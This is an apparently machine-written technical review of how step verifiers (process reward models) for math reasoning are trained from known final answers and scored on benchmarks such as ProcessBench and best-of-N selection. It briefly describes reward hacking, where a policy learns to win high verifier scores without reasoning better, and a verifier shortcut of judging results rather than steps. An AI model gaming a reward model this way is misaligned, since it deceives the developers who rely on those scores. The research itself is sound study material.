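# Using known final answers to score reasoning steps, and how step verifiers perform without them

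## Step rewards, known answers and how step verifiers are scored

A large language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its working and then stating an answer. Developers who want to train such a model, or to pick the best of several solutions it has written, need to grade either the final answer or each line of the working. If the right answer is already known, a short program can check the model's answer by comparing two numbers. Grading the working takes a competent reader, which is slow and expensive, so much research since 2022 has tried to use the known answer to infer which lines were good.

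A small problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A school buys 6 boxes of 15 pencils. It gives 2 pencils to each of 24 pupils and divides the rest equally between 2 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The answer is 21. Suppose a model writes:

1. The school has 6 × 15 = 90 pencils.
2. The pupils receive 2 × 24 = 48 pencils.
3. That leaves 90 − 48 = 52 pencils.
4. Each classroom gets 52 ÷ 2 = 26 pencils.

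Each numbered line is a step. A prefix is the question plus the solution up to some step, so this solution has four prefixes, each containing the one before. The outcome label is a single yes or no for the whole solution. Here it is no, because the solution's answer is 26 and the correct answer is 21. A step label marks one line as right or wrong. Steps 1 and 2 are right, and step 3 is wrong because the remainder is 42.

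Step 4 is hard to label because it divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, discuss a nearly identical case and conclude that the correctness of steps after a first error is open to debate. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid this problem by labelling prefixes. A prefix is wrong if it contains an error, so every longer prefix is wrong too. Under this rule, the labels for the pencil solution are right, right, wrong, wrong, and finding the first wrong prefix is the same task as finding the first wrong step.

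An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM), or step verifier, gives a score or verdict to each step. Both are usually language models adapted to output a number between 0 and 1, and they are trained in much the same way. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the training penalty as −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)], where r is the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and p is the model's score. A PRM that scores a faulty step at 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, and one that scores it at 0.1 incurs about 0.1. Labelling costs more for a PRM because it needs a label for every step it learns from, while an ORM needs only one per solution.

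### Correctness and value

A step's score can mean either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to end in the right answer from that point on. The second quantity is called the value of the prefix. After step t, it is Pr(final answer correct | question, steps 1 to t), and it depends on which model completes the solution.

The pencil problem shows how much they can differ. The values below are invented for illustration. The weaker model often makes subtraction errors and rarely checks earlier lines, while the stronger model usually checks them.

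| Prefix ends after | Contains an error? | Value with the weaker model | Value with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Step 3 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Step 4 (solution ends) | Yes | 0 | 0 |

With the stronger model, a prefix that contains a plain mistake has a value of 0.90, because the model will probably correct 90 − 48 to 42 and continue from there. With the weaker model, a prefix without any mistake has a value of only 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept the flawed prefix and reject the sound one. The value equals the outcome label only once the solution is complete. Even the outcome label can mislead about the steps. If step 4 had read "52 ÷ 2 = 21", two errors would have cancelled and the solution would have passed.

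Researchers disagree about which quantity a PRM should estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines step quality as the prefix's probability of success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term PRM for models that estimate step correctness, and notes that others use it for models that estimate value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) would reserve the term for models that estimate correctness and call the other kind value models. Anyone comparing two published verifiers first has to check which quantity each was built to estimate.

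Self-correction also complicates the correctness reading. If step 4 had fixed the subtraction and reached 21, the solution would still count as wrong under the rule that a wrong prefix stays wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore limit their main treatment to solutions without self-correction. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the working contains an unresolved error. For each step, their verifier estimates the chance that the step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the chance that it repairs a broken one. This seems to describe current models better, since they often go back over their own work.

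Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure progress rather than correctness, because a model searching for a solution may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the right answer. They define progress as the change in value from before the step to after it, and measure it with a separate model, the prover, which continues from each prefix. In the table, step 3 lowers the value by 0.30 for the weaker model but only 0.05 for the stronger one, so with a very strong prover the mistake would barely change the value. A very weak prover is no better, since it fails from every prefix. With suitable provers, Setlur and colleagues found that search guided by progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an ORM.

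That is good evidence about finding right answers, but it does not help someone who wants to know where a solution goes wrong, such as a teacher marking an exam. For that purpose, a verifier should estimate whether each step is correct.

### Where a known answer can enter

A known answer can enter at three points, and each has different consequences for what happens when no answer is available.

The known answer can be used to make the verifier's training labels. The simplest example is the outcome label. A more elaborate method samples many completions of a prefix and counts how many reach the known answer, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value. Human annotators and prompted language models can also label steps while seeing the answer. In all these cases, the finished verifier needs only the question and the solution.

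The verifier can also take the known answer as an input, alongside the question and the solution. In AURORA, Tan and colleagues train a PRM that can take a reference answer both in training and in use. The reference can be just the final result, without working. They also give the answer to the language models that label their training steps. The reference is optional, but a verifier that relies on it may do worse without it.

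The last way to use known answers is in the reward during reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several solutions to a question whose answer the developers know. A program extracts each solution's final answer and compares it with the known one. The training algorithm then makes solutions with matching answers more probable and the others less probable, and repeats this over many questions. After training, the policy works without the known answers.

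*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a well-known example of training a model with known final answers. The model, R1-Zero, had to put its answer to each mathematics problem in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a fixed rule could check it. It wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the algorithm adjusted each solution's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This example leaves out a further reward for correct formatting. Over the training run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

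The weakness of this method is that it gives the whole solution a single reward. If the pencil solution were among the 12 failures, training would make its two correct steps less probable along with the bad subtraction. If all 16 solutions failed, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the question, a problem that Gan and colleagues stress for hard questions. Step rewards are an attempt to fix this. But a step verifier is a trained model that makes errors, and a policy can learn to get high scores from it without reasoning any better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI left learned reward models out of its reasoning training for this reason. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, and process rewards as dense but produced by a fallible model. R1-Zero did well with rewards for final answers alone, so step rewards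 have to improve on a strong baseline.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first full comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a natural-language task. It used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters.

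One version of the model learned from final answers, starting from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. When each wrote 96 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, final-answer error was nearly the same, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on final answers and 11.4% for the one trained on human solutions. In one of the bad traces, the model reached the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace error figures are imprecise because each rests on 200 problems and depends on how many raters had to object. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one was enough.

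Uesato and colleagues also trained an ORM and a PRM to choose among the imitator's 96 solutions. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, with GSM8K's full worked solution to refer to. The two verifiers performed similarly, with final-answer error of 14.8% for the ORM and 14.1% for the PRM, and trace error of 4.4% and 3.5%. The ORM's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They thought this was probably because recognising a bad step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. They warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer.

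OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) followed with far more labels and a harder test, the MATH set of competition problems. The team built its verifiers from GPT-4. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They had the final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one route. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and many later verifiers train on it. The team deliberately picked solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from its best verifier so far, so the dataset is not a random sample of a model's work. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer.

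The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, clearly beating both an ORM and majority voting. But the ORM had trained on different and far more numerous solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model trained on the same solutions and the large PRM supplied the labels instead of human annotators. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. This appears to contradict the near-tie on GSM8K, but Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew.

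They labelled steps only up to the first mistake for two reasons. The first was to keep the comparison fair. For a sound solution, step labels and an outcome label give the same information, that everything is right. For a flawed one, step labels that stop at the first mistake add only its location, and labels beyond that point would have given the PRM a larger advantage. The second reason was to limit the labelling work. Where no final answer is easy to check, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording its location takes little extra effort. The practice has become the norm, and it also spares annotators from ruling on cases like step 4 of the pencil problem.

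### ProcessBench and its F1

The most direct test of a step verifier is to give it solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if any. ProcessBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 3,400 such solutions at four levels of difficulty, with 400 for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets draw on olympiad-level mathematics. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

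Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Three of them judged each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team dropped the solutions on which three never agreed, about 30% of the total, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions and answers, which the verifiers under test usually don't have. The team also drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so the mix does not match what any one policy produces.

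Scoring uses two accuracies. On flawed solutions, the verifier must name exactly the step the experts named; noticing that something is wrong somewhere earns nothing. On sound solutions, it must accept every step. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. One of the team's own verifiers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K, reached 48.0% on the flawed MATH solutions and 90.1% on the sound ones:

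F1 = 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 ÷ (48.0 + 90.1) = 62.6

The ordinary average would be about 69, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker of the two figures, which stops a verifier from scoring well by approving everything. One general model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find errors accepted 100% of the sound GSM8K solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors, giving it an F1 of 26.8. Published headline scores are usually the plain average of the F1 scores on the four subsets. For the PRM800K-trained verifier, those are 68.2, 62.6, 50.7 and 44.3, which average 56.5. A single F1 also doesn't show whether a verifier more often rejects sound solutions or fails to locate errors, so a developer who plans to discard every solution it rejects should look at the two accuracies separately.

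### Best-of-N selection

The other common test needs no step labels. A policy writes N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the tester checks the final answer of the top-scoring one. The 78.2% in *Let's Verify Step by Step* comes from this kind of test.

A PRM's step scores must first be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, treating the product as the probability that every step is right. If a PRM gave the steps of the pencil solution scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the product would be about 0.06. A common alternative is to take the minimum, here 0.10.

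A best-of-N result is easier to interpret alongside majority voting accuracy and pass@N. Majority voting picks the most frequent final answer without a verifier, so a verifier that cannot beat it adds nothing to the selection. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, which is the highest accuracy a verifier can reach by choosing among them. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 94% when p = 0.3 and N = 8. Both figures depend on the policy, so the amount a verifier can improve on majority voting does too.

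Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2%, and the ceiling was 74.7%. Neither verifier beat majority voting. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 64.9%, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%. On ProcessBench the order of the two verifiers reversed, with the one trained on human labels averaging an F1 of 56.5 and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels averaging 40.1.

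The one-point gap on best-of-8 is too small to support a conclusion, but the sixteen-point gap on ProcessBench is large enough. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a verifier isn't penalized for giving the highest score to a solution that reaches the right number through a bad step. ProcessBench counts that as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs tend to give their lowest score to the step that states the final answer, a sign that those models had shifted from judging the steps towards judging the result.

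## Learning step scores from outcome labels alone

The easiest way to label steps is to copy the outcome label onto all of them. If a solution's final answer matches the known one, every step counts as right, and otherwise every step counts as wrong. Many of the resulting step labels are false, and the methods in this section differ mainly in how they handle these errors.

### Copying the label onto every step

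ProcessBench measures the error. Its annotators looked for wrong steps in every solution, and Zheng and colleagues report how many of the 1,700 solutions with correct final answers contained one.

| Source of problems | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
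| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The copied label "right" is nearly always true for grade-school problems, but for the hardest problems it is false for at least one step in about half of the solutions. Training that rewards only final answers would therefore often reinforce bad reasoning on those problems. The error rate probably rises with difficulty partly because the annotators could reject a step for leaving out a necessary justification, and olympiad problems require more justifications.

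The shares also depend on the models that wrote the solutions, which were open Qwen and Llama models from 2024. The team left the weakest models out of the two hardest sets. The share rose with difficulty for every model, and no model had a notably higher share than the others. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise when they had people annotate a separate sample of correct-answer solutions from one Qwen model. A stronger model would probably have lower shares on the same problems, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current policy does on GSM8K or MATH.

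Copying a wrong answer's label to every step also mislabels correct steps. Annotators found at least one wrong step in more than 99% of solutions with wrong answers. But in the pencil problem, copying would mark the two correct multiplications as wrong along with the bad subtraction. In the two olympiad-level sets, many of the first errors fall between the second and sixth steps, and copying mislabels every correct step before them.

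A verifier trained on outcome labels copied to every step learns to estimate the value of each prefix, which is the probability that a solution starting with that prefix ends in the right answer. This is because its score for step t depends only on the solution up to that step. If 40% of the training solutions with a given prefix end in the right answer, the usual training loss, averaged over those solutions, is lowest when the verifier outputs 0.4. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats copying as a way to train a value model that needs less data than Monte Carlo estimates but is less accurate. In the paper's tests, a model trained on step correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, while a value model was better at detecting late ones.

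Gan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and trained one verifier on copied outcome labels and another on the human step labels in a fifth of PRM800K. The verifier trained on human labels was better at finding errors, with a ProcessBench F1 of 56.6 against 37.6, but the one trained on copied labels was better at finding right answers. In best-of-N selection, averaged over six policies, the copied-label verifier reached 73.9% and the human-label verifier 69.1%. They were also compared using beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones after each step. On 500 MATH problems, the copied-label verifier reached 75.2% in one setting, against 59.8% for the other. Copied labels may therefore work well for someone who only wants more right answers, but finding where a solution fails requires better labels.

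### Making room for doubtful labels

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step labels copied from the final outcome but adds a third output for doubtful steps. For each step, the verifier gives three probabilities that sum to 1: right, wrong and "buffer". Training raises the sum of right and buffer when the copied label is "right", and the sum of wrong and buffer when it is "wrong". The verifier can then give a correct multiplication in a failed solution a high buffer probability with little penalty, whereas an ordinary verifier would be trained to mark it wrong.

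This leaves an obvious loophole, since a verifier that puts everything in the buffer satisfies every label. Sun and colleagues therefore switch the buffer on and off at random. The penalty for a step labelled "right" is

−log(p_right + b · p_buffer),

where b is 1 with probability p_buffer and 0 otherwise. They also remove the buffer from the last step, whose label is the most reliable, and give that step extra weight.

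The buffer reduces the effect of false labels. For example, a step might have the copied label "right" and probabilities of 0.2 for right, 0.6 for buffer and 0.2 for wrong. The slope of the penalty with respect to p_right determines how strongly the label influences training. The ordinary penalty has a slope of 1/0.2 = 5, while the random buffer gives an average slope of 0.6/0.8 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.75, so the label has roughly half the influence.

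Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the random switch rules out the all-buffer solution, but the proof appears to have the sign of a slope reversed. With p_buffer at 0.99 and p_right at 0.01, the average penalty is about 0.05, so minimising that average exactly would still lead to the all-buffer solution. The switch probably works because, in practice, training takes each random draw as given, and every draw of 0 shifts probability out of the buffer.

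The experiments are better evidence. The team trained a verifier from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, without using its automatic Monte Carlo step labels. The verifier reached an F1 of 53.0. Zhang and colleagues had trained the same model on the same collection with those step labels and got 28.9. Training on human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5.

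When Sun and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data without the random switch or the extra weight, F1 was 28.5. The switch raised it to 34.3, and tripling the weight of the last step raised it to 49.1. Most of the gain therefore came from weighting the last step, where the copied label is nearly always true. But doubling the data to 40% lowered F1 to 41.7, and only the full set brought it to 53.0. With swings of that size, the 3.5-point gap to human labels could easily have been larger or smaller.

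### Reading step rewards out of an outcome model

Another approach trains only an outcome model and gets the step scores by arithmetic. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed. Training changes the other, π_θ, so that it makes correct solutions more probable than the reference does and incorrect ones less probable. Apart from a scaling constant, the score of a whole solution y is

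r(y) = log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)].

The best-performing version treats 1/(1 + e^(−r)) as the probability that the answer is right and trains it on the outcome label with cross-entropy loss.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a text is a product over its tokens and the logarithm is a sum. The sum can be cut at the step boundaries, which gives step t the reward

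r_t = log [π_θ(step t | prefix before t) / π_ref(step t | prefix before t)].

If the four steps of the pencil solution had rewards of +0.4, +0.3, −1.5 and −0.6, the total would be −1.4, and the model would put the chance of a right answer at about 0.20. The third step would lower that chance the most. These scores are called implicit process rewards because nobody has to label the steps.

These scores are still closer to value than to correctness. If e is raised to the running total of the rewards up to step t, the result equals the average of e^r(y) over the reference model's possible completions of the prefix, because the probability ratios for the remaining text average to 1. The running total is therefore a forecast of the final score from the prefix.

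On MATH, the implicit models outperformed the baselines in the original tests and took far fewer resources to develop. Adding more solutions per problem helped more than adding more problems, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further gain. Implicit models did less well at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues measured F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3 for EurusPRM, a pair of 7-billion-parameter verifiers built with this method. The first accepted only 42% of the error-free GSM8K solutions and 20% of the error-free OlympiadBench ones. An ordinary ORM about ten times larger scored 38.9 when applied to each prefix in turn. EurusPRM gave its lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, and in best-of-8 selection it scored more than four points below majority voting.

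Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, report higher scores for the same two verifiers, 34.5 and 46.6. The discrepancy may come from a different choice of cut-off for turning log-ratios into verdicts. They class the second verifier as trained partly on a stronger model's judgements, so only the first counts as trained on outcomes alone. They also applied the implicit method to a Qwen3-4B model themselves, and it reached 26.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. AutoPSV, another method that learns step scores from outcome labels, reached 28.6 and 45.3.

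### Applying the outcome label only at the end

Gan and colleagues avoid copying by connecting the steps to each other. Their method, reasoning state propagation, tracks the probability p_t that the working contains no unresolved error after step t. The verifier's estimates of the chance that step t breaks sound working, a_t, and the chance that it repairs flawed working, c_t, update it:

p_t = p_(t−1) · (1 − a_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) · c_t, with p_0 = 1.

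Suppose the pencil solution has p = 0.95 after step 2, and the verifier gives the bad subtraction a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05. After step 3, p is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.10. If step 4 had corrected the subtraction, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.1, p would have risen to about 0.81.

The outcome label applies only to p after the last step. Training adjusts the earlier break and repair estimates only to the extent that they affected that final value. A flawed step followed by a right answer is no longer a contradiction, because a later repair can explain the right answer.

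The full method combines human labels from a fifth of PRM800K with outcome-labelled solutions from a public collection called AceMath-RM, in a ratio of one to three, and reaches an F1 of 65.8. The same design gets 58.3 with human labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone. The outcome-only score is much higher than the 37.6 that copied outcome labels gave from the same starting model, partly because the data is clean. AceMath-RM includes only solutions with high-confidence labels, selected using a large reward model, and this filtering should remove many right answers with flawed working. Raw outcome labels on hard problems would probably do less well.

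The outcome label's influence on an earlier step is multiplied by 1 − a − c at every step in between. In the trained verifier, this factor was below 0.1 in absolute value for about half of all steps, and three such steps would reduce the signal at least a thousandfold. Yet when Gan and colleagues blocked the signal from reaching earlier steps, F1 fell from 65.8 to 61.8. Either the factors were larger early in training, or most of the benefit comes from the minority of steps with large factors.

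Fan and colleagues use a verifier that writes out its reasoning. Their method, TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision), prompts a language model to examine a solution paragraph by paragraph, then give a verdict on each step and on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict on the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the step verdicts.

For each solution, the model writes several such assessments, and the training algorithm adjusts each one's reward by the group's average, as in R1-Zero's training. The adjusted reward applies to every token of an assessment, including its reasoning and step verdicts. An assessment that identifies the bad subtraction in the pencil problem is more likely to conclude that 26 is wrong, so training makes this kind of checking more common. After training, the developer reads off the step verdicts.

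With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions to MATH training problems, TIPS raised the F1 of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 63.8 to 77.7. A second version of the model, which reasons at greater length, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. This second version scored higher than every other trained verifier in the comparison and prompted general models such as GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4), but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the first model's assessments of 60 solutions. The model had located the first error in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those 47.

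Before training on outcome labels, both models located errors better than the 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels. The outcome labels seem to have strengthened an existing ability to check mathematics, so the results don't show that 3,200 yes-or-no labels can teach that ability from nothing.

In one control, the model had to print its verdicts without reasoning first, and training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, from 47.5. In another, Fan and colleagues trained the first model to *solve* problems, rewarding correct final answers, and its F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Training with TIPS did not change the same model's score on AIME 2026 and lowered its score on another competition. The improvement in checking therefore did not come from better problem-solving.

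### What the theory promises

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome labels are inherently harder to learn from than step labels. They model a solution as H steps, in each of which the policy takes an action in some state and earns a reward. Under process supervision the data include every reward, while under outcome supervision they include only the total.

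The learner has a list of M candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. It picks the candidate whose step rewards, added up over each solution, come closest to the observed totals in the least-squares sense. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the average that the learned reward function assigns to it. Given N solutions, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant,

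|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(M/δ) / N ).

To keep the error below ε, the amount of data N must grow in proportion to H³ · C(π) / ε². Doubling the number of steps H could take eight times as much data, but the requirement does not grow exponentially with H. Learning from step rewards also requires data in proportion to C(π), so outcome supervision needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in H.

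The main assumption is in the coverage coefficient C(π), the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data did. For example, a solution might have 20 steps with two options each, where the options don't affect which state comes next. If the data come from random choices and π always takes the first option, the ratio at each step is 2, so C(π) is 2. The ratio for whole solutions would be 2^20, or about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision seemed to need coverage of whole solutions, but the theorem shows that coverage of individual states and actions is enough.

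The proof must account for errors that cancel, since a learned reward might be too high on one step and too low on another and still get every total right. But suppose many different solutions pass through the same state. If the error accumulated before that state varied between solutions, the later steps could not cancel it in every case, and some totals would be wrong. So the accumulated error at a commonly visited state must be nearly the same across the solutions that reach it.

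This argument depends on different solutions reaching the same state, which seldom happens with a language model because the state is the entire text so far. Once two solutions diverge, they never share a state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole solutions. The comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds because both require the same coverage, but C may be so large that neither guarantee is useful in practice. The main theorem also assumes a fixed dataset collected in advance, whereas much reinforcement learning generates new solutions during training.

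Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that the advantages of *any* policy μ can serve as step rewards, because a policy trained to maximise them is the best policy for the original reward. A step's advantage relative to μ is the change in value it produces, which is Setlur and colleagues' progress measure with μ as the prover. If the learned scores have a mean squared error of ε, the loss is at most 2H√(Cε), plus the optimiser's own shortfall.

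The changes in value over a solution add up to the final outcome minus the starting value. Since the starting value is the same for every solution to a question, correct solutions always total more than incorrect ones. Adding up the values themselves can favour the wrong solution. A correct three-step solution with values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 totals 2.4, while an incorrect six-step solution that stays at 0.6 for five steps and then drops to 0 totals 3.0. With a starting value of 0.5, the changes add up to +0.5 for the correct solution and −0.5 for the incorrect one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a case in which rewarding values loses at least a third of the attainable reward.

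The theorem guarantees the best policy but does not address how quickly training finds it, so it is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that a very strong prover is unhelpful. With such a prover, the policy gets little more than the outcome reward.

Fan and colleagues take a different route and ask how much a verifier's written reasoning must reveal about the steps. Let D be the true outcome label, Y the list of true step labels, Z the written reasoning, and R what the model has already computed from the question and solution before it starts to reason. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains given R, and I(Z; D | R) is how much of it the reasoning removes. If the final verdict is wrong with probability e, and h(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability, the two bounds are

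I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e)

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R).

The first inequality holds because a model cannot often be right about an uncertain outcome unless its reasoning carries information about that outcome. The second means that this information must also be about the steps, except for at most the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all the step labels are known. For example, if the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 10% and the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.9 − h(0.1) − 0.2 = 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.23 bits about the steps. At an error rate of 30%, the result is negative, so the bound is uninformative.

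The guarantee can fail in three ways, one for each term. The model may be able to guess the outcome without reasoning, which makes H(D | R) small. Training may fail to reduce the error rate. The step labels may carry little information about the outcome. Fan and colleagues add a failure that the formula doesn't cover, which is that a weak model may be unable to express what it has found as sound step-by-step reasoning.

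The guarantee is modest even when all the conditions hold, because the outcome is a yes or no and the bound can never exceed one bit. A verifier that must find the first error in an eight-step solution, or report that there is none, chooses among nine possibilities, which can take up to 3.2 bits. Its reasoning could satisfy both inequalities while establishing only that the solution contains an error somewhere.

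### The measured gaps

| Verifier | Starting model | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied labels, Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Outcome | 37.6 |
| Implicit rewards, Fan and colleagues' rerun | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcome (197,000) | 41.5 |
| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Outcome | 53.0 |
| State propagation, outcome labels only | Qwen3-4B | Outcome | 56.2 |
| Ordinary PRM, Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Human, a fifth of PRM800K | 56.6 |
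| State propagation, full method | Qwen3-4B | Human and outcome | 65.8 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcome (3,200) | 77.7 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcome (3,200) | 85.2 |

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any observed disadvantage of outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The table gives this some support. Verifiers trained only on outcome labels score between 37.6 and 85.2, a much wider spread than the gap between outcome and human labels within any one method. In Gan and colleagues' design, that gap is only about two points.

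The theorem, however, bounds the error in a policy's average reward, which ProcessBench doesn't measure. A reward function can get that average right while crediting the wrong steps. The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up to the outcome, but human judgements of correctness don't, since 259 Omni-MATH solutions were judged flawed despite having right answers. Best-of-N accuracy and search are closer to what the theorem covers, and the outcome-only version of state propagation did better there than the version with only human labels, by 74.2% to 72.0% in best-of-N selection and by 69.5% to 59.7% in beam search. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions used different solutions and different amounts of data.

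Outcome labels and human labels don't seem interchangeable for locating errors. Using both gave a score of 65.8, well above either alone. When Gan and colleagues raised the ratio of outcome-labelled to human-labelled solutions from one to nine, search and reinforcement learning improved, but ProcessBench F1 hardly changed. If outcome labels only provided the same information less efficiently, adding more of them should have raised F1 too.

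ProcessBench's counts allow a rough test of the TIPS bounds. Half of its solutions have right answers, so the outcome starts with one bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether a solution contains a wrong step reduces this to 0.11 bits on GSM8K, 0.37 on MATH, 0.53 on OlympiadBench and 0.70 on Omni-MATH. The last term of the second bound can't exceed these figures, but if it is close to them, outcome training provides much less information about steps on hard problems. The first TIPS model's gains fit this pattern, at 19.8, 13.9, 10.9 and 10.9 points on the four sets. The second model's gains of 37.4, 17.6, 24.0 and 20.6 points don't fall steadily. All the training solutions came from MATH problems, so neither series is a clean test.

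The contrast is sharper outside mathematics. An agent that searches the web or calls tools can fail because it never took a necessary action, even though no step it took was clearly wrong. Fan and colleagues trained three models on such tasks and measured how often each found the first faulty step. The average gains were 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points, and the third model got worse on one set of questions.

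Fan and colleagues also observed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learning a shortcut during training. It quickly became better at judging final answers, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then declined. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. A developer without step labels would see only the rising outcome accuracy. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the written assessments start getting shorter, which helped in their experiments.

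## Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

Monte Carlo estimation has been the usual way to label steps without human annotators. A model finishes the solution from a given prefix several times, which measures the prefix's value more directly than outcome labels do.

The model that finishes the solutions is called the completer. If it writes K completions after step t, the estimate is

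c_t = (number of completions that reach the known answer) / K.

A soft label is c_t. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does. Suppose a completer continues the pencil solution eight times after the bad subtraction in step 3, and only one attempt corrects 90 − 48 to 42 and reaches 21. The soft label for step 3 is 0.125, and the hard label is 1, meaning "right".

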